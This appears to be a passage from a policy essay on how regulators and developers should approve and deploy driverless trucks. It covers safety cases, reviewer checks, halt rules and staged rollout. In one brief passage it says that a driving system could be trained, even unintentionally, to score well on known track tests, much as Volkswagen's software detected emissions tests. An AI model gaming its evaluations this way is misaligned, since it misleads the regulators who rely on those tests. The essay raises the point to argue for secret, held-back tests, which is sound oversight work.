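Marc Scribner, a policy analyst at the Reason Foundation, supports safety cases because nobody yet agrees on the right performance standard or how to test it (Reason, *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks*, 2026). He is right about driving as a whole, but regulators could already set tests for parts of it, such as detecting a dark car at night. If a company chooses its own pass marks, somebody else needs to check them.

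Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. The highway bill never reached a vote of the full House, and Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026) predicts that Congress will extend the existing law instead. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, but the truck provisions may well return. Streetsblog USA's *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026) reports that Rick Larsen, who is likely to chair the House transportation committee, has said he won't start from scratch.

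States can add their own requirements. A 2025 Texas law requires companies to get state authorisation for commercial driverless service, but they qualify mostly by declaring that they meet the conditions. FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* reports that California's permit system differs from the approach in at least 26 other states.

### California's permits

California requires a company to test with a driver aboard, then without one, before it can apply to deploy its trucks commercially. Each stage requires at least 500,000 miles for heavy trucks. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* allows up to 400,000 of the miles at each stage to come from other states if the company also supplies the reports California requires. Aurora might therefore be able to count many of its driverless miles in Texas.

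The safety case must cover equipment faults, harm that occurs when nothing has broken, AI, cybersecurity and daily operations. The department may bring in outside experts to review it. To approve deployment, officials must be satisfied that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk". Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out that the rules do not define this term. Two reviewers could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same evidence.

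The application fee is $3,275. At $300 an hour, that would pay for about 11 hours of an expert's time, or 80 seconds for each of the nearly 500 claims Aurora counted for driving without an operator. California will need much more money than that for a serious review.

### Europe, Britain and the United Nations

The European Union uses type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle design before the manufacturer sells it. EU rules from 2022 cover fully automated vehicles, including goods vehicles on fixed routes between depots. The authority and a testing organisation audit the company's safety management, examine its hazard analysis and test the vehicle. A manufacturer can still cheat, as Volkswagen did when its diesel cars passed European type approval with software that detected the emissions test and behaved differently during it. A developer could also train a driving system,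 even unintentionally, to do well on a known set of track tests, so the authority should keep some of its tests secret.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a named company responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives itself. Giving regulators false safety information, or withholding it, can be a crime. The government planned to bring the full system into force in 2027.

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations working party approved a global regulation for automated driving, with support from the United States, China and the EU. It combines a safety case with an audit, physical tests and monitoring in service. Covington notes that the regulation will have no legal force in the United States unless NHTSA adopts it through its own rulemaking.

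### Approval for aircraft

An aviation regulator and a manufacturer agree early which requirements a new aircraft must meet and how the manufacturer will show that it meets them. The regulator follows the work and issues a type certificate only when it accepts the evidence. An airline then needs separate approval for its operations, training and maintenance. A learned component has to go through this process too, and EASA limits how critical its function may be.

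Regulators cannot check everything themselves, so the FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to do part of the checking on its behalf. These employees know the design best, but their employer wants the aircraft approved. Boeing employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX, so the aircraft's approval did not mean that FAA staff had examined every important decision.

### How a reviewer works

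A reviewer with a few weeks cannot repeat several years of testing, so it makes sense to begin with the questions whose answers could invalidate the most evidence.

The reviewer checks whether the trucks stay within the operating domain in the safety case by comparing it with the dispatch rules, trip logs and weather records. If the safety case excludes rain but 10 of the last 1,000 trips took place in rain, the rule for keeping trucks out of rain isn't working, even if those trips went well. California requires companies to certify that their vehicles cannot drive themselves outside the domain. A reviewer can test this by trying to dispatch a truck when the forecast is outside the limits.

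The reviewer checks that the evidence matches the version the company is releasing by comparing the version numbers of the software, maps and sensors on the trucks with those on each test result. Where they differ, the developer has to explain why the old result still applies. In an early safety analysis, Boeing described MCAS as moving the 737 MAX's tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. The version Boeing put into service could move it by 2.5 degrees, and some officials who reviewed the aircraft did not know this.

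*Did anyone check the simulations against reality?* A good check is to have the developer predict the results of new track tests before running them. Suppose the developer uses the simulator to predict a range for the detection distance in each of 50 tests, and claims that each range has a 95% chance of containing the result. About 47 or 48 results should fall within their ranges. If only 40 do, the claim is almost certainly wrong, because an accurate simulator would produce 40 or fewer only about once in 6,000 sets of 50 tests. The reviewer should choose the tests, because the developer may pick conditions that the simulator already handles well.

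The reviewer reads the list of unresolved risks, including who at the company accepted each one and the reason given. An empty list probably means the team did not look hard enough. If someone accepted thirty risks in the week before launch, the reviewer should find out what changed that week.

*What result would have stopped the launch?* The answer should be in a document written before the tests. If nobody can name such a result, the tests probably did not influence the decision. A past delay is also useful evidence. In October 2024, for example, Aurora moved its launch from the end of that year to April 2025 to allow more time for validation. This suggests that unfinished work could delay the launch, but not that a bad result could have cancelled it.

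The developer can also test the reviewers by planting errors in a copy of the safety case. If the reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors and 30 real ones, they are finding about 60% of errors, so there are probably about 50 real errors, with 20 still to find. This estimate is too low if the real errors are harder to spot than the planted ones.

### How safety cases fail

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight, probably because leaked fuel had reached a very hot air duct. All 14 people aboard died. The Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for it for the Ministry of Defence only a few years earlier.

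Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had missed the key dangers. He called its production "a story of incompetence, complacency, and cynicism". BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. A representative of QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without reading the reports. Many of those involved assumed that an aircraft that had been flying for more than 30 years was safe, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

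A reviewer who asked for the list of open hazards could have found much of this in an afternoon. The inquiry also shows that an independent adviser must read the evidence and be able to refuse to sign without losing future work.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She wants engineers to try to show how the system could be unsafe, because that is how they find hazards. She also points out that there is little evidence safety cases work better than other methods.

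Defenders of safety cases reply that any approval process can suffer from this bias. The 737 MAX went through conventional certification, and Boeing still made a convenient assumption about how fast pilots would react. A written argument at least lets a critic see the assumption and challenge it. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep the method but rename the documents "risk cases" and make them shorter and easier to understand.

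Other defenders have changed how engineers write the argument. In *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of Carnegie Mellon University propose that a team should become more confident only as it resolves defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong), not as it accumulates successful tests.

Leveson is right about the bias, and a developer who has promised investors a launch date is especially prone to it. But her criticism is a better reason to change who writes and checks safety cases than to abandon them. A developer could have a separate team write the case against launching, and reward its members for finding serious problems. The person deciding on the launch should read both cases.

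### Growing the fleet in stages

Even a good review will miss some faults, so a developer should start with a few trucks and add more only if they perform well. For example, it could start with 20 trucks, each driving 500 miles a day, and double the fleet after every million miles without a serious problem.

| Trucks | Days to drive a million miles |
|---|---|
| 20 | 100 |
| 40 | 50 |
| 80 | 25 |
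| 160 | 12.5 |

The fleet would reach 320 trucks after about 188 days, but the last stage is so short that it could pass without a storm. A growth rule should therefore set a minimum number of miles, days and types of weather.

Regulators need to hear about problems while the fleet is still small. NHTSA opened its investigation of Avride in May 2026 after reviewing video and the company's incident reports, according to Covington. The current federal order requires companies to report the most serious crashes within five days. The SELF DRIVE Act would allow 30 days. A fleet of 200 trucks would drive 3 million miles in that time. The bill would also require quarterly mileage reports, but only for five years.

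California also collects reports of system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), officials can respond by limiting a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that they can also suspend the company's permit if federal trucking regulators order a vehicle out of service. The power to set specific limits is more useful than a choice between a full ban and no action because officials can, for example, take trucks off wet roads as soon as a fault appears in rain.

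### A worked halt rule

A company should decide in advance what would make it stop its trucks. After the Lion Air crash in 2018, the FAA estimated that the 737 MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash followed within five months. If the agency had set a risk limit beforehand, it would have found that estimate harder to accept.

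Hard braking is a useful warning sign for trucks because it happens much more often than crashes. Suppose testing has shown that a fleet normally has two hard-braking events per 100,000 miles. If the events are independent, the chance of *k* or more in the next 100,000 miles is

$$P(X \ge k) = 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{e^{-2}\,2^i}{i!}$$

The company checks the count after every 100,000 miles, which takes 20 trucks ten days and 200 trucks one day. The last column shows the chance of halting at the first full check if a fault has raised the normal rate to eight.

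| Events that trigger a halt | Chance of a false alarm per check | False halts a year, 20 trucks | False halts a year, 200 trucks | Chance of catching a fourfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.3% | 1.9 | 19 | 90% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 0.6 | 6 | 81% |
| 7 | 0.45% | 0.17 | 1.7 | 69% |
| 8 | 0.11% | 0.04 | 0.4 | 55% |

For 20 trucks, seven is a reasonable limit. It would stop a healthy fleet about once every six years and would usually catch a fourfold rise within two checks. With 200 trucks, the same limit would cause a false halt about every seven months, because the company would check ten times as often. The company might then choose eight. But managers who dislike false alarms could keep raising the limit, so someone outside the operations team should have to approve any change.

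This rule often misses smaller changes. If the rate doubled to four, a limit of seven would catch the change in only 11% of checks. The company should therefore also count events over each million miles, where it would expect 20. Halting at 33 gives almost the same chance of a false alarm per check, 0.47%, but catches a doubling 88% of the time.

Real events also come in clusters, since one badly marked work zone can make several trucks brake hard on the same day. If clustering doubled the variance of the count, a limit of seven would cause false alarms nearly eight times as often, or more than once a year for 20 trucks. The company should set the limit from its own records and adjust the expected count for weather and roadworks.

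The worst fault might not raise the count, because a truck that fails to detect a stopped car does not brake for it. Some events should therefore stop the fleet the first time they happen, such as a truck hitting a person or a recording showing that a truck passed close to a stopped car it never detected.

If the danger is not immediate, the company can halt the fleet by sending out no new trips and letting trucks already on the road reach the next depot. It should not normally order every truck onto the shoulder at once. Before restarting, it should identify the cause or show that the count was a false alarm.

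### Recalls and retraining

US manufacturers must tell NHTSA about a safety defect within five working days of identifying it, and fix it free of charge. For a driverless fleet, the recall can be a software update that reaches every truck overnight. That is much faster than waiting for owners to visit a garage, but a faulty update can also reach every truck overnight.

An update may also remove only one cause of a problem. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because they could drive past stopped school buses, but the January 2026 violation in Austin came from a remote assistant's wrong answer. The company had to fix its procedures as well as its software. It also needs evidence that the fix works. If its cars used to pass one in every 200 stopped school buses, Waymo would need 600 encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that they now do so less often.

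A developer can limit the damage from a faulty new version by trying it on a few trucks first. If 10 of its 200 trucks ran the new version, they would cover 100,000 miles in 20 days. The trial trucks need to drive the same routes at the same times as those still running the old version. If the new version does worse, the developer should be able to return to the old one immediately.

A retrained network needs more scrutiny than most updates because retraining can change unrelated behaviour. In aviation, the manufacturer needs approval for the change before airlines can fly with it. In California, seven kinds of change require a heavy-truck company to update its safety case and drive another 250,000 test miles. Covington's examples include changing the level of automation and the days of operation. The permit form describes these as changes to "operational parameters", so a company might be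 able to retrain its perception network without having to update the safety case or repeat the test miles, as long as its trucks keep to the same routes and hours.

Even if retraining did trigger it, 250,000 miles would be too few to rule out a serious decline. At the normal rate, that distance would produce about five hard-braking events. If the company rejected the new version at 11 or more events, it would wrongly reject a good version 1.4% of the time but catch a doubling of the rate only 42% of the time. A regulator should therefore also test the retrained network on its own held-back set of encounters, and replace any encounter once the developer learns what is in it.

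## Weighing the cost of waiting against the cost of deploying too early

Every test, review and trial delays deployment. If driverless trucks are already safer than human drivers, people will die during the delay in crashes that the trucks would have avoided. If the trucks are more dangerous, releasing them early will cause more deaths. Developers and regulators have to decide when to deploy before they know which is true.

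### The argument for speed

1. Crashes involving large trucks kill more than 5,000 people a year in the United States.
2. Driverless trucks would prevent many of these deaths.
3. The later companies release them, the more people die.

NHTSA's *Large Trucks* (2026) counts 5,340 deaths in crashes involving large trucks in 2024. Only 25% of the fatal crashes happened on interstates, where driverless trucks do most of their driving, so driverless trucks that stay there could affect only about 1,300 of those deaths.

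It is less clear how many deaths driverless trucks would prevent. *Driverless trucks can save lives on America's roads* (Black, 2026) argues for rapid adoption and reports an analysis of crashes in 2024 involving trucks over 19,500 pounds. These crashes killed 4,100 people, and truck drivers were probably responsible for about 800 of the deaths. Driverless trucks that never caused a crash, but were no better than humans at avoiding other people's mistakes, would therefore prevent about 20% of the deaths.

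Faster reactions could raise that figure. But in 21% of fatal crashes between a large truck and one other vehicle, the other vehicle rear-ended the truck, which better truck driving can rarely prevent. Eliminating drunk driving would also help less in trucks than in cars. According to NHTSA, 4% of truck drivers in fatal crashes were over the general alcohol limit, compared with 25% of car drivers.

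A delay also causes fewer deaths if something else makes trucking safer in the meantime. Fong argues that safe roads depend on regulation and social investment, and that the industry treats safety too narrowly as a technical problem. Regulators could, for example, enforce basic rules against the small carriers that routinely break them. That is a good reason to pursue both regulation and automation, but it doesn't justify holding back a truck that is known to be safer.

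### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

RAND researchers Kalra and Groves quantified this argument for cars in 2017. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of their scenarios.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
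| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release does better partly because the cars improve as they drive more, becoming about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) examines 500 scenarios and reports that waiting never led to fewer deaths in the long run. Waiting came close to matching early release only when the cars improved quickly without widespread deployment, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible. That seems less implausible now that developers can train and test software in detailed simulations, although some faults, such as Waymo's trouble with school buses, still appear in service.

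More importantly, every early release in the study begins with a car that is 10% safer than the average human driver. The study therefore shows that holding back a safer car for decades leads to more deaths, but it does not cover releasing a vehicle that might be more dangerous than a human driver. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety.

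Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model calculates deaths from whatever the user assumes and does not predict how fast the cars will spread or improve. The 500 scenarios are therefore not 500 pieces of evidence. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse ran Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles, and said that this had no influence on the work.

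### Aurora's replay of 29 fatal crashes

The industry's most direct evidence that driverless trucks would save lives is a simulation of 29 fatal crashes on Interstate 45. Aurora's software replaced the driver who had started each crash, and it avoided all 29. According to Axios' *How Dallas became the proving ground for autonomous trucks* (2023), Aurora studied 32 crashes and judged 29 relevant to its operations. Beuse (2023), in *Preventing fatal collisions*, adds that Aurora also varied the vehicles' speeds and positions and saw "consistently strong performance", but gives no figures.

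In *Driverless, not ruleless*, a post on Aurora's website, Interiano (2026) cites the result to support federal rules and says that "autonomous trucks" would have avoided every crash. But Aurora tested only its own software.

Replaying human drivers' fatal crashes with the software in control cannot reveal crashes that only the software would cause. Suppose human drivers have 100 fatal crashes, and over the same distance the software would avoid all of them but cause 120 others. It would get a perfect score in the replay and still have more fatal crashes than the humans. Human truck drivers cover about 67 million miles for each fatal crash, and the replay leaves out all the miles they drove safely, where the software might cause a crash by, for example, braking for a shadow.

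It is also unclear how many of the 29 crashes a fleet of driverless trucks would have prevented. Black reports that when a truck and another vehicle collide, the other driver is three times as likely as the truck driver to be responsible. At that rate, trucks would have started about 8 of the 32 crashes. Either Aurora chose crashes that trucks had started, or some of the vehicles it replaced were cars. Either way, the perfect score does not mean that driverless trucks would prevent every fatal truck crash.

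Waymo's simulations of fatal crashes in Arizona, unlike Aurora's on Interstate 45, also covered drivers who had to respond to someone else's mistake. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, report that whenever the software failed to improve the outcome, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. They warn that an automated fleet may have different crashes from human drivers, so the results are not a full estimate of safety. Aurora later used a similar approach for 14 fatal crashes on Interstate 5 in California, placing its software in various positions in the scene.

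### The argument for caution

1. Nobody knows how often driverless trucks will have fatal crashes.
2. One fault can cause the same crash again and again across a fleet.
3. The people who die will not have agreed to take the risk.
4. An early disaster could set the technology back.

CBS News' *When will driverless 18-wheelers hit North Texas highways?* cites Aurora's record of nearly 440,000 driverless miles without a collision attributed to its system. John Nohinek, a lawyer who represents people injured in truck crashes, replied that US truckers drive more than 190 billion miles a year. Nohinek has an interest in the matter, but Aurora's mileage is far too low to establish a fatal crash rate. The trucks may still be safe, and Waymo's record gives some reason for optimism, but companies should expose few people to them while they find out.

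A fault shared across a fleet is also a serious danger. Waymo's cars, for example, kept passing stopped school buses in Austin even after a software update. The harm depends on how many trucks share the fault and how long engineers take to find and fix it, so this is a strong argument against expanding quickly but a much weaker one against running a few trucks.

The objection about consent is strongest for people outside the truck, who make up most of those killed in truck crashes. *Poll* (Ardary, 2026) reports that Texans support the idea of self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from companies. People can support the technology without accepting an unknown risk from a particular truck. Nobody agrees to share the road with an exhausted human driver either, and other motorists benefit if driverless trucks are safer. But while nobody knows whether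 they are, the company earns the revenue and other people bear much of the risk. The company should therefore publish its evidence before it expands.

Past disasters have mostly set back the companies responsible. After its robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023, Cruise lost its California permits and its chief executive resigned. Cruise's troubles also stemmed from a false report it admitted filing about the crash. FreightWaves reports that General Motors has lost more than $8 billion on Cruise. Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora two years after the Tempe crash. Waymo kept growing after both crashes. A truck crash that killed several people could still provoke a wider reaction, and Kalra warned that a backlash over even a relatively safe vehicle could halt the whole industry.

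### Weighing lives saved against lives lost

Suppose driverless trucks take over 5% of the driving that now leads to 5,000 deaths a year. With human drivers, that share would lead to 250 deaths. If the driverless trucks are 20% safer, they save 50 lives a year. If they are twice as deadly, they cost another 250. If *p* is the chance that they are safer, the expected number of lives saved each year is

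$$50p - 250(1-p)$$

This equals zero when *p* is 250/300, or about 83%. A developer who was 75% sure its trucks were safer should not release them on this scale, because the expected result would be 25 extra deaths a year. The break-even chance depends on how many deaths the trucks could prevent or cause.

| If the trucks are safer | If they are more dangerous | Break-even chance that they are safer |
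|---|---|---|
| 20% fewer deaths | 20% more deaths | 50% |
| 80% fewer | Twice as many | 56% |
| 50% fewer | Twice as many | 67% |
| 20% fewer | Twice as many | 83% |
| 20% fewer | Five times as many | 95% |

Supporters of rapid release could fairly object that nobody would let trucks twice as deadly as human drivers run for a whole year. If the company stopped them after a month, the loss would be about 21 lives instead of 250, and the break-even chance would fall to 29%. But these lower figures assume the company recognises the problem and acts within a month, which regulators failed to do after the first 737 MAX crash.

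### Why small stages are better

With human drivers, 0.1% of truck driving would lead to about five deaths a year. AI-driven trucks would prevent one of those deaths if they were 20% safer, but add five if they were twice as deadly. Deployment would still break even at an 83% chance that the trucks are safer, but a mistake would kill 50 times fewer people, and the company would still learn from about 330 million miles of driving.

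Suppose a developer thinks there is a 70% chance that its trucks are 20% safer than human-driven ones and a 30% chance that they are twice as deadly. Deploying them immediately on 5% of truck miles would lead to an expected 40 extra deaths in the first year, compared with 0.8 if they ran on 0.1% of miles for that year.

If each fatal crash kills one person, the safer trucks would average four fatal crashes in the trial year and the deadlier trucks would average ten. The developer could expand to 5% only if there were five or fewer fatal crashes. The safer trucks would pass this test 79% of the time and the deadlier trucks 7%. In the year after the trial, this plan would save 22 lives on average.

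If the trucks were safer all along, starting small would lead to 49 deaths in the trial year that a release at 5% would have prevented. The safer trucks would also have a 21% chance of failing the test. A developer who was 95% sure that the trucks were safer would do better to expand at once, but about 500,000 driverless miles are too few to justify that much confidence.

Aurora already plans to expand in stages. It targets 200 trucks for late 2026 and 30,000 for 2030, and FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* reports that it expects to have 1,000 by the end of 2027. Asianet Newsable's *Aurora’s Driverless Ambition Meets Wall Street Shrug* reports that each truck averages more than 225,000 miles a year. The table assumes this mileage and the average death rate for large trucks on all US roads.

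| Trucks | Share of US large-truck miles | Deaths a year at the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.01% | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 3.4 |
| 30,000 | 2% | 102 |

If the trucks are 20% safer than human drivers, keeping 200 of them off the road would lead to about one more death every seven years. But if a one-year delay also pushes back all later growth by a year, it could eventually lead to about 20 more deaths, because 30,000 trucks would save about that many lives a year. Either way, growing from 1,000 trucks to 30,000 puts far more lives at stake than the first launch did. Within a year, 1,000 trucks could drive enough miles to show whether they are as safe as human drivers, so Aurora should make further growth depend on their record and set rules for when to halt at each stage.

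*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, a formal version of staged release by Bishop and colleagues. The developer calculates a cautious lower bound on the chance of completing a set amount of future driving without a failure, and uses that bound to limit early deployment. Driving without failures then raises the bound, which can justify a larger stage.

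Evidence from one operating domain counts only partly in the next. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a developer starts out 80% confident in the system. Its confidence rises to 84.4% after 200 situations without a failure in the new domain, and to 89.9% when 1,000 from the old domain are added. Further evidence from the old domain would add little. Difficult situations are less common in the example's new domain than in its old one. A company moving from dry Texas highways to snowy mountain roads will meet more of them, so it should count less of its old record than the example does.

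### Why the sum is different for airliners

Accidents on US passenger airlines killed about 70 people from 2010 to 2025, nearly all of them in the 2025 collision near Washington. That averages between four and five deaths a year. If a new piloting system took over 5% of flights and was 20% safer, it would save about one life every 23 years. Delaying the system would therefore lead to very few additional deaths, while a single crash it caused could kill more than 150 people.

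Because the accident rate is so low, a new system could also easily be much more than twice as dangerous. If the bad outcome were ten times as many deaths, the break-even chance would be 98%.

A small trial can also show much less about the safety of airliners than of trucks. Suppose 30 airliners, roughly 0.1% of the world's fleet, each fly 3,000 hours a year with a system ten times as dangerous as today's crews. If airliners now have one fatal accident per 10 million flight hours, these 30 would have one about every 11 years. Driverless trucks ten times as deadly as human drivers, doing 0.1% of truck driving, would kill about one person a week. Airlines therefore cannot rely on a small trial to show that removing a pilot is safe.

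The argument for deploying quickly is stronger for small private aircraft, whose accidents kill more than 300 people a year in the United States. An emergency system such as Garmin's Autoland can save lives even if it often fails, but its developer still has to show that it rarely takes over when the pilot is well.
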